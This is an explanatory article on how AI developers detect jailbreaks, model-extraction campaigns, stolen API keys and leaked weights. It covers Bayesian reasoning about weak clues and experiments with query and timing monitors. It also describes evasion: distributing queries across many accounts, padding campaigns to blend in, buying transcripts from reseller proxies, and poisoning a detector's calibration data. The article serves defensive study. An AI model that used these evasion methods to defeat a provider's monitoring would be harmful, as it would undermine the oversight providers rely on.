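# How AI developers detect jailbreaks, model extraction and leaked weights from indirect evidence

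## What developers are trying to detect, and how weak clues add up

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their developers own or rent. Customers send requests and receive answers through a chat page or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). The provider, the company that runs the model, can log these requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It also holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider.

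Attackers try to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, collect its answers in bulk to train a rival, or copy its weights. Providers rarely see this happen directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable traces that are more likely if an attack is under way than if it is not. Nearly all indicators also have harmless explanations, so much of the work of detection is judging how much a handful of them should change a reasonable person's opinion about whether an attack is happening.

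### Three events and their traces

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It gives the attacker an answer that the provider meant to withhold, and it is more useful the wider the range of questions it works on. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so one person's discovery can help everyone who hears of it. A jailbreak is in circulation once people other than its finder use it.

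Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, which the provider can see. Providers run classifiers, smaller automated systems that label requests or outputs, for example as harmful. They can recognise a string of blocked requests followed by a similar one that goes through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of Claude, describes a search of this kind. An AI company sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for making Claude write out its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then built a larger operation on the few that had worked.

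Once a jailbreak spreads, the same unusual wording may appear in otherwise unrelated accounts, on a forum, or in an outside complaint. A good jailbreak stops triggering alarms, so the number of blocked requests falls just as the attack starts to work. Providers also can't search data they don't store. Anthropic's report describes a platform for life scientists that hid the content of its requests by using a zero-data-retention service, where nobody keeps a copy of the exchange.

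An extraction campaign is organised, unauthorised querying of a model to collect outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Covert distillation gives a rival the core capabilities of a stronger model without its safety measures, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. How much the rival gets depends partly on how many outputs it can collect, so campaigns need many queries, which are hard to hide completely.

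Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists three signs of the campaigns the company had found by February: huge volume concentrated in a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. Each prompt can look ordinary on its own. The post's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request any consultant might make. An innocent explanation is much less likely when tens of thousands of variations on that prompt arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

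A campaign is hard for a provider to see when its requests are spread out. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes companies that spread their work over several providers and cloud platforms, and over third-party aggregators that obscure who the user is. A campaign can also proceed without sending any queries of its own. Reseller proxies, also called transfer stations, resell access to models and hide who is asking, and some save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts it had bought from such intermediaries. In a case like that, the provider's logs may contain only genuine questions from real users.

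Leaked weights are the most complete loss because the thief has the model itself. They can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the provider has no account to close. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, give some idea of the result. A CBS News piece about them is titled *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

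The theft of a model's weights may show up as an odd login, an unusual read of the storage that holds them, or a large transfer out of the network. Much later, a model may surface that behaves suspiciously like the stolen one, or someone may offer the files for sale. In between, the provider may have no evidence. The thief runs the model on their own machines, so the provider sees none of the queries, and methods that rely on request logs can't detect them.

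### Stolen access looks like all of them

Stolen access means using a model through someone else's account or key while the provider still holds the weights. It is worth treating separately because it can be mistaken for any of the events above.

When an account with a clean record suddenly starts asking for help with break-ins, the cause might be a new jailbreak or a thief using the account. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the logs, the customer appeared to have turned hostile. A stolen key can also produce a burst of traffic that resembles an extraction campaign. Sometimes the traffic is part of one, since reseller proxies often run on keys stolen from legitimate companies.

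Access through accounts can be mistaken for a weights leak. This confusion is less obvious, but it has come close to happening. Anthropic also says that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. An outsider who compared the two services at the time could have found a near-perfect match and concluded that Moonshot had a copy of Claude, when it only had access through a proxy network's accounts. The difference matters because a provider can revoke keys and close accounts, even if new ones soon replace them, but those measures don't affect a copy of the weights on someone else's computers.

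### Direct and circumstantial evidence, detection and attribution

Direct evidence, such as a transfer log that shows the weights leaving the network, records the event itself. Circumstantial evidence requires a further inference, because something other than an attack may explain it. Most of the evidence providers have is circumstantial, such as several accounts sharing a payment card or an abrupt change of topic.

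Whether evidence is direct depends on the claim. If a provider's staff successfully run a jailbreak posted on a forum, they have direct evidence that it works, but only circumstantial evidence that many people use it. Providers occasionally get direct evidence of an extraction campaign. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, which was copying Claude, also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work, and so sent Anthropic its plans.

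Detection means establishing that an activity exists, and attribution means working out who is behind it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists these as separate steps, with attribution only "where the evidence allows". The two steps need different evidence. Repetitive prompts about coding can reveal a campaign, but they do little to identify the company behind it, since every competitor wants good coding data. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it disclosed in February using network addresses, request metadata and reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. For Moonshot, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, another Chinese developer, the metadata and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its published product plans. Timing is a fairly weak clue on its own, because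 it would also fit any rival with a launch at about the same time.

Shared infrastructure makes attribution even harder. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator could correctly conclude that an account is fraudulent and that Alibaba used it, but wrongly attribute all of its traffic to Alibaba.

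### Bayes' rule in odds form

Circumstantial clues can still add up to a strong case. The rule for adding them up is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. If H stands for "the attack is real" and E for the clue, then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

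The left side gives the odds that the attack is real after seeing the clue. The first bracket gives the odds before seeing it, which depend on the base rate, meaning how common the attack is among all the cases examined. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the attack is real than if it is not. When the clue is a flag from an automated test, the likelihood ratio is the test's detection rate (the share of real attacks that it flags) divided by its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). A clue that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks suspicious.

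In an example with invented numbers, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are colluding in an extraction campaign. It runs a test on every account's queries that catches 90% of colluding accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test flags 22,500 colluding accounts and 99,750 of the 9,975,000 innocent ones, so only about 18% of the flagged accounts are colluding.

The odds form gives the same answer. The starting odds are 25,000 to 9,975,000, or 1 to 399. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90. Multiplying the two gives odds of 90 to 399, or a probability of about 18%. The flag was good evidence, since it raised the probability from 0.25% to about 18%, but a reviewer who believed every flag would still be wrong more than four times out of five.

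The provider then checks the flagged accounts for a second clue, the use of a particular prompt template. Half of the colluding accounts use it, compared with one in a hundred innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 50. If the template and the query test are independent, the odds rise to 4,500 to 399, and about 92% of the accounts that show both clues are colluding, even though neither clue is convincing alone.

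### When clues share a cause

That 92% depends heavily on the two clues being independent, meaning that innocent accounts that tripped the query test are no more likely than other innocent accounts to use the template. Suppose instead that many of them tripped the test because their owners were running the same evaluation script, which contains the template, and that the template therefore appears in 25% of flagged innocent accounts rather than 1%. The template's likelihood ratio among flagged accounts is then 50% divided by 25%, or 2, and the final probability drops to about 31%.

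| Accounts in the invented example | Colluding | Innocent | Share colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 25,000 | 9,975,000 | 0.25% |
| Flagged by the query test | 22,500 | 99,750 | 18% |
| Flagged and using the template, clues independent | 11,250 | about 1,000 | 92% |
| Flagged and using the template, shared innocent cause | 11,250 | about 24,900 | 31% |

The template is equally common among colluding accounts in the last two rows, but the analyst is using it to rule out a different set of innocent accounts in each. An analyst has to calculate each new likelihood ratio among the cases that remain after the earlier clues, not in the whole population.

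Anthropic noticed that the accounts it tied to DeepSeek had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. An honest company running one script from several accounts on one corporate card could show all three, so an analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. The metadata that led Anthropic to specific researchers at the lab was much stronger evidence of who was responsible, because a shared script would not produce it.

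Dependence between samples also makes detectors look better in tests than the evidence supports. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), an experimental study by an independent researcher, tested a monitor on 960 samples of harmless traffic and found no false alarms. If the samples had been independent, that would have put the false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share news, deadlines and users. If each week counts as one sample, the result shows only that the rate is below about 12%.

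### Rare attacks and the base-rate problem

In computer security, the poor performance of the 90% test is known as the base-rate problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of it, written about systems that search a computer network's logs for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick.

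Axelsson imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so only twenty records are evidence of an attack. The share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. A detector that catches every intrusion still needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the share falls to 58%. If it catches them all but the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to around 2%.

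The same holds in the invented example. Raising the query test's detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift the share of correct flags from 18% to only 20%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift that share to 69%. A detection rate is therefore close to meaningless without a false-alarm rate, and interpreting the two together also requires some idea of how rare the attack is.

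Usually nobody knows that last number. The 25,000 colluding accounts in the example are invented, but the figure is close to the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic counted in the campaigns it disclosed in February. If only 2,500 accounts were colluding, the share of correct flags would drop to about 2%, and the independent template clue would raise it to 53% instead of 92%. An honest analyst would try several base rates and check whether the conclusion holds.

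The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. Axelsson counted bundles of log records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper in operations research, counts users, and finds that even when a good detector flags a user, the chance that the user is a hacker may be no more than 50%. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the choice of which alarms to act on depends on costs as much as on probability. A provider that tests accounts, groups of accounts and weeks of traffic has a different base rate for each, and should not apply a percentage from one to another.

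Axelsson was also concerned about how people respond to false alarms. There were no experiments on security staff, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A reviewer who has cleared four innocent customers in a row is likely to look less carefully at the fifth.

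### The usual innocent explanations

To estimate a false-alarm rate, an analyst needs to know who the innocent users are and what they do. A few kinds of users cause much of the difficulty.

Large business customers resemble extraction campaigns on nearly every crude measure. An insurer sorting a million claims will send repetitive prompts on one subject, day and night, perhaps from several accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes in its summary of the agencies' advice that heavy business use can generate some of the same signals, so volume alone does not establish extraction.

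Benchmarking is even harder to tell apart from distillation, because the behaviour can be identical. Researchers and customers measure models by sending them standard sets of questions, often the same ones a distiller would want answered. Khilar simulated harmless teams that ran a well-known set of school mathematics problems from three or ten accounts. They set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses. For instance, AI developers routinely ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain the grade, but the same request can be used to harvest the strong model's reasoning.

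Ordinary users can look like a coordinated group when their prompts are similar. A company's scripts send the same wording from many accounts, and a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems in one evening. Khilar gives both as examples of ordinary users coordinating unintentionally. Popular software tools have a similar effect when they add identical instructions to every user's request. Shared network addresses are no more reliable as evidence that accounts are linked, since a university or an office may put thousands of people behind one address.

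Safety researchers can be hard to distinguish from malicious jailbreakers because their job is to send forbidden requests in many variations and record which ones get through. The logs would show the same sequence of blocks followed by a success that marks a malicious search. A provider can ask researchers to register and treat registered accounts with less suspicion. These accounts still deserve some suspicion, because Anthropic found that security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations were among the routes attackers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

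News can change the behavior of many users at once. An outbreak of disease will raise the number of questions about the pathogen, and a widely shared post about a jailbreak will bring in thousands of people who only want to see whether it works. Product launches have a similar effect. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The strength of that clue depends on how many ordinary heavy users also switch on the first day.

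Signs of leaked weights can also have innocent causes. Engineers make backups and move model files between data centres, and two models may resemble each other because their developers trained them on similar public text.

A list like this helps an analyst decide where to look next. If a company script would explain both the repeated wording and the synchronised timing, a third clue of the same type adds very little. Evidence that the accounts paid with stolen cards is much more useful, because an honest company would not use them. But stolen cards are better evidence of fraud than of distillation, since a reseller proxy may serve all sorts of customers from the same fraudulent accounts.

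### What it means to find nothing

A quiet monitor is evidence too, and Bayes' rule handles it in the same way. The likelihood ratio of silence is the chance that the test misses a real attack divided by the chance that it stays quiet when there is none:

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a provider thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is running a campaign, and its test has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the test detects 90% of campaigns, the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If the test detects only 10% of campaigns, the ratio is about 0.91 and the probability falls to 48%, so the provider has learned almost nothing.

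How much developers can learn from a monitor raising no alarm depends on the attack. In a final test on 17 weeks of real chat traffic, the most robust of Khilar's detectors caught a simulated campaign built from a ready-made mathematics dataset every week, with about 2% false alarms. It caught a campaign designed to blend in with ordinary users in only 4% of weeks. Under the test's conditions, a week without an alarm would be strong evidence against the first campaign but would barely change the odds of the second. A report that a monitor found nothing is therefore incomplete unless it includes which attacks the monitor would have caught.

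When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is less reassuring than it seems. On Axelsson's hypothetical network, the probability that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds is almost exactly 1, whatever the detection rate, because intrusions are so rare that any given event is almost certainly harmless before anyone checks. A detector that was switched off would do nearly as well. Since this confidence comes from the base rate, it doesn't help a provider that already has some other reason for suspicion.

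More weeks without an alert do not always provide more evidence that nothing is wrong. If there is an even chance that a campaign is under way, ten quiet weeks from a test with a 10% weekly detection rate lower that chance to about 28%, provided each week gives the test a fresh opportunity. But if the test misses the campaign because of how the campaign works, it will keep missing it, and ten quiet weeks are little more evidence than one. For example, monitoring the accounts of someone who buys transcripts won't reveal the queries that produced them, because the buyer never sent those queries. Similarly, a monitor that reads incoming requests cannot see what a thief does with leaked weights on private hardware, so years of normal traffic are no evidence that the weights are still safe.

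## Experiments on detecting extraction from queries alone

When payment cards, network addresses and devices fail to link the accounts in an extraction campaign, the provider still has the queries those accounts sent. Early detectors examined one account at a time, so attackers could defeat them by using more accounts. Newer detectors examine many accounts together and reliably catch simple campaigns in experiments, but no one has shown that they work when a campaign makes up as small a share of traffic as it would at a large provider.

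### Tests that judge one account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early detector, protected models that classify images. Attackers at the time had few real images and generated artificial ones by altering earlier queries in steps of a controlled size. To detect this, PRADA measures the distance from each image a client sends to the nearest earlier image from that client that the model put in the same class. An ordinary client's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker's distances cluster at a few values because software chose the steps. Once a client has sent about 100 queries, PRADA raises an alarm if the distances fit a bell curve too poorly.

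On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, it missed one attack at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A threshold strict enough to catch that attack also set off many false alarms on harmless series of photographs taken as a car approaches a sign.

PRADA depends on the attacker's queries being artificial. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on protecting image models, shows that PRADA barely reacts to natural images from a different source, even when they make up 30% of the queries. People who extract language models mostly send natural text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran the original PRADA test on text and got alarms on 51.6% of harmless users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams. The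 likelihood ratio was just under 1, so an alarm did not help identify attackers.

Juuti and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts can evade the test, because it only compares queries from the same client. In Khilar's simulations, 50 accounts split about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. A detector that needs 100 queries would take three weeks to collect enough from any account, and would still have only a small sample of plausible questions sent at an ordinary volume. The per-account tests in those simulations caught at most 1% of campaigns.

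### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues stopped treating the account as the unit. Their detector takes a window of traffic, normally 1,500 queries from any number of users, and tests whether the window as a whole differs from normal traffic. A small language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that queries with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a sample of normal queries using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

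MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the normal sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

Similarity is close to 1 for two queries with nearly identical embeddings and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. If the window is normal, its queries resemble the normal sample as much as they resemble each other, and the result is about zero. As an invented example of an abnormal window, suppose the average similarity is 0.5 within the window, 0.3 within the normal sample and 0.25 between them. The result is then 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.3, and it can be this high even if no single query looks odd.

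The detector sets its threshold without examples of attacks, by comparing 1,000 pairs of normal samples and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. This should give about 5% false alarms, but the reported rate is only 0.3%, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 normal samples. Averaging removes much of the random noise, while the threshold comes from single, noisier comparisons. With one sample instead of 20, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%.

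The tests covered 14 pairings of an extraction method's queries with normal traffic. The MMD test flagged every window that contained only attackers' queries, 93.7% of windows in which they made up a tenth, and 59.0% when they made up a twentieth. Another method, which measures how far queries lie from the average normal query, flagged 70.5% of windows in that last group, but also 14.2% of harmless windows. Its alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with roughly 200 for the MMD test, though the second figure is very approximate because it is based on a handful of false alarms.

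Much of this performance depends on the window size. On five of the pairings, the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 1.2% with 100-query windows to 74.4% with 1,500-query windows. Attackers who chose their queries to evade the test had modest success. In one setting, they reduced detection at the same false-positive rate from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the model they trained on the answers also fell, from 76% to 67%.

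The detector is more vulnerable to errors in its sample of normal traffic. When Liu and colleagues made attackers' queries 5% of that sample, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows. It also missed nearly every window with the same 5% mixture, because that mixture now counted as normal.

### How Khilar's monitor works

The MMD test detects that something in a window is unusual, and Khilar set out to find the group of accounts responsible. The experiments use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treat each scrambled network address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 of the accounts in a week's traffic with 50 colluding ones, each about as busy as a typical user. The monitor then goes through five steps.

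1. It turns every query into an embedding.
2. It condenses each account's queries into a topic profile, which Khilar calls a fingerprint. For each of 300 random frequencies ω, the monitor adds up one term per query, ρ(ω) = Σ exp(−i ω·x), where x is the query's embedding. Each term works like an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the subject of the query. Arrows for similar subjects point the same way and add up, while arrows for scattered subjects cancel.
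3. It subtracts the profile that ordinary queries from the preceding four weeks would have produced, and rescales the result by how much such queries normally vary. A popular subject no longer makes an account stand out.
4. It checks whether accounts depart from normal in the same direction. Colluding accounts that draw on the same material do, and they form a block in the table of comparisons between accounts. The monitor extracts the strongest pattern in the table, its leading eigenvector, and takes the fewest accounts that carry half of its weight as the suspect group.
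5. It scores the group by how strongly its queries concentrate on a broad subject relative to how strongly they cluster as near-copies. An alarm sounds if the score is higher than in 99% of past samples of harmless traffic.

The last step uses whole past weeks of traffic because the common shortcut of simulating harmless traffic by shuffling accounts or queries makes the threshold too low. Shuffling removes the patterns that homework deadlines and shared scripts create, which make ordinary users look coordinated.

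The original version had a weakness in step 4. A single user with one strong interest, such as a student who asks only about chemistry homework, could dominate the table, while a padded campaign, in which natural queries dilute the useful ones, showed up only weakly. Khilar's remedy was to compare only the direction in which each account departs from normal and ignore how far it departs. Fifty accounts that each spend half their queries on mathematics still depart in the same direction. Khilar calls this hollowed selection because it blanks out the diagonal of the table, where each account is compared with itself. A multi-group version scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

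### The benign-coordination barrier

A search for unusually coordinated accounts will find some group every week, because ordinary users coordinate too. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it is the score that the most distinctive harmless group exceeds in only 1% of weeks.

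Some campaigns can't clear it. Let α be the false-alarm rate the provider will accept, and let π be the share of harmless weeks that contain a look-alike group, whose queries follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. Since the test has no means of distinguishing the two, it raises an alarm in look-alike weeks exactly as often as in campaign weeks. That frequency is the test's power, another name for its detection rate. Look-alike weeks alone therefore produce false alarms in π × power of all harmless weeks. This can't be more than α, so:

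power ≤ α / π

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, and a harmless group whose queries look just like an extraction campaign's turns up in 10% of weeks, no test that uses only the queries can detect more than 10% of such campaigns. If look-alikes turn up in half of all weeks, the limit is 2%. To detect more, the provider has to tolerate more false alarms or find other evidence that separates the two groups.

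The bound matters most for campaigns that relay real users' requests, like the forwarding that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. If the relayed requests follow the same pattern as other users' requests, a monitor that uses only queries can't distinguish them. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and real ones may leave traces, for instance if one account carries several people's conversations at once.

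A campaign that imitates ordinary users imperfectly is harder to detect, but still detectable. If weeks are independent, the best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the average log-likelihood ratio from one week of the campaign. For a 1% false-alarm rate, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so a campaign with a D of 0.5 would take about nine weeks to detect, and one with a D of 0.05 almost two years.

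Waiting that long also has a drawback for the attacker. About 1.5% of ordinary WildChat queries fall in the mathematical region that Khilar's simulated attacker targets. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 queries a week, an attacker could send roughly 290 such queries while behaving like a normal user. Khilar calculates that the attacker could safely send only about 51 more if the provider knew which accounts to watch.

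### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of traffic. Repeated adjustments on the same data tend to make results look too good, so Khilar ran the final test once, with frozen code, on 17 later weeks from May to September 2024. The table gives the share of weeks with an alarm, in samples of 64 to 252 accounts.

| Traffic in Khilar's final test | Original | Hollowed | Multi-group |
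|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Simple campaign from a mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to blend in | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark run, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, but only hollowed selection still worked against padding. Its detection rate was 50 to 57% across three simulated campaigns. The rate rose to 89% with a different embedding model and to 96% when the method examined each week's whole population. The false-alarm rate was about twice the intended 1%. The false alarms fell in only two or three of the 17 weeks, so the true rate could be quite different.

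In the development weeks, when the original version raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts in the flagged group were colluding, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign. That is enough to start an investigation, but closing those accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

Khilar considers contaminated history the most serious threat to all the detectors. When the campaign's traffic was already present in the weeks used for calibration, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the multi-group version's fell from 89% to zero. A longer history gives little protection because the threshold is the score that 99% of past samples stay below, so the campaign's own scores start to determine it once the campaign appears in more than 1% of those samples. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of older calibration data and checking how far the threshold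 has drifted from it.

### What an undetected campaign gains

A campaign that evades detection may still fail if the answers it collects are useless for training. To test this, Khilar trained a small model on the question-and-answer pairs each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 3,000 queries, the simple campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points and the padded one by 7.6. The best campaign that evaded every detector added 4.4 points, or 42% of what the simple campaign gained. The attacker in these tests ran short of questions that were both useful for training and typical of real users.

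The 42% figure is a weak basis for any general claim. It comes from one small model, two training runs and 400 test problems, so 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. The answers came from datasets and old logs, not from a live model. A relay gets realistic questions from its customers, so it would not face the shortage of them that limited Khilar's attacker.

Hiding the queries also stopped reducing the copying model's gains when it already had most of the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, apparently because it was learning only how to format its answers. Padding made no measurable difference to that gain. A developer that wants to refine a fairly capable model might therefore need few queries and be able to conceal them without reducing the benefit.

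### Small campaigns and harmless benchmark runs

The colluding accounts in the final test made up a large part of the traffic. When their share fell to 2.5% or below, no detector was usable, because each one either missed most campaigns or raised too many false alarms. A large provider would face a share closer to 0.05%, or fifty accounts among 100,000.

Khilar kept the campaign the same and surrounded it with more and more ordinary accounts. The original detector's success rate fell from 100% when the campaign made up 20% of accounts to zero when it made up 0.5%, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. When Khilar gave the scoring step the correct list of colluders, their score was above the threshold every time, so the evidence was still present in the larger populations. The detector failed at step 4 because harmless groups had become more prominent than the campaign. The multi-group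 version found 93 to 100% of unpadded campaigns with hindsight thresholds, but the best threshold a provider could have set in advance had a 5% false alarm rate.

Harmless benchmark runs are a problem at any scale, because they set off the original detector as often as distillation did. The detector caught 94% of campaigns that used questions written by people and 79% of those that used machine-generated questions, though Khilar had expected the score to pick up something specific to machine-generated ones. The detector responds when several accounts share a subject that is rare in ordinary traffic, whatever their reason.

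This affects how strongly an alarm indicates extraction. The original version's rates in the table give a likelihood ratio of 86% divided by 1.8%, or about 48. If one harmless week in ten included a benchmark run like Khilar's, harmless weeks would set off the alarm about 10% of the time and the ratio would drop to about 8. A provider would need to know how often its customers run benchmarks to tell which ratio is closer to its own.

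### Why the two studies report different false-alarm rates

Khilar also ran a version of the MMD test on the WildChat data. Its false alarm rate was 11.6%, compared with the intended 1% and the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues had reported. The test caught 60% of simple campaigns.

The main difference is probably in what each study counted as normal traffic. Liu and colleagues took normal queries mostly from single-purpose datasets such as film reviews or news, split each dataset at random, set the threshold on one part and measured false alarms on the other. The two parts differ only by chance, with no busy users who fill a window with one subject and no change from month to month. Khilar set thresholds on earlier weeks and tested them on later ones, with real users who kept returning to their own interests. Nearly all the other detectors in that comparison also exceeded the intended false-alarm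 rate, which suggests the cause is the traffic more than anything peculiar to MMD. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, flagged 12% of later harmless weeks.

Khilar's version also differed in its embedding model, sample sizes and similarity measure. The embedding model probably matters little, since Liu and colleagues also tried Khilar's and still had a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The effects of the other differences are unknown. Running the same test on one collection of traffic, split once at random and once by date, would show how much of the gap comes from calibration.

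Calibration doesn't fully explain the results. When Khilar adjusted the thresholds in hindsight so that every detector had 1% false alarms, the MMD test caught 58% of simple campaigns and the original version of Khilar's monitor caught 80%. The 11.6% figure is more realistic for a provider, which has to apply a threshold set on past traffic to traffic it hasn't seen yet. Liu and colleagues themselves list drift in normal traffic as a limitation.

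### Chat logs as a stand-in for API traffic

WildChat records people typing into a chat page, while many extraction campaigns use the API, where much of the ordinary traffic comes from software. Business scripts repeat templates and run on schedules, so the benign-coordination barrier may well be higher there. Network addresses are also a poor substitute for accounts, because an office can appear as one user and a person who switches networks can appear as several. Khilar left out accounts with little activity, but a patient attacker would use such accounts to avoid detection.

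The simulated campaigns are also flawed because Khilar assembled some colluding accounts from queries by many different people, which makes them less focused than any real user. Hollowed selection ranked even accounts filled with random real queries as more suspicious than most harmless traffic. The results for campaigns designed to blend in could therefore be wrong in either direction.

The amount of ordinary coordination changed even within WildChat. Khilar measured it as the ratio between the strength of the strongest pattern in the table of accounts and that of the strongest pattern after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the final weeks. Only providers can measure it on real API logs, and Khilar has published a script for doing so.

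### Fingerprinting the software that spreads queries

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses no query content, only three items from a provider's request log: the account that sent each request, the time the request arrived and the time the answer finished. A campaign with many accounts needs software, which Khilar calls the dispatcher, to decide which account sends each request.

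Suppose a campaign has eight workers, each of which waits for one answer before sending its next request, and 40 accounts among which the dispatcher chooses at random. No more than eight requests are ever in progress, and the total stays steady, because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. The accounts take turns. Khilar measures this with the ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

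The ratio is 1 for independent users. If each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time, the expected ratio is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2. A dispatcher that goes through the accounts in a fixed order leaves another trace, because accounts next to each other on its list tend to be busy at overlapping times.

Khilar tested the method on live servers with simulated customers, and then on three separate hours of logs from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models. The Chutes logs contain no known campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups of accounts to each hour. The detectors classified 10 of the 11 as expected every time and flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts.

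The most useful result applies to campaigns that a provider has already partly uncovered. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked all other accounts by how well their timing fitted the campaign's. With 20 minutes of data, among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts, it ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen unrelated one 94 to 100% of the time for four common types of dispatcher. This could help find the rest of a campaign when the content monitor flags only a minority of its accounts, as it often does. But a good ranking can still produce a poor list when campaign accounts are rare. In an earlier live test with 703 accounts, Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign contained. For one type of dispatcher, 72% of the selected accounts belonged to the campaign, and for another only 29% did.

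Searching without any starting accounts worked less well and missed the simulated rotation in all three hours of Chutes traffic. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, a much narrower range than chance would produce. A second search, which Khilar designed after seeing the first results, found another group of 56. Both groups looked like relays that rotate through a list of accounts. Khilar doesn't claim that either was abusive, and such relays may be legitimate on an open platform.

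A simulated company that spread one queue of work over ten of its accounts looked exactly like an extraction campaign. If there were ten such honest groups for every campaign, only about 9% of the groups found by a blind search would be campaigns. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to extend an existing extraction alarm.

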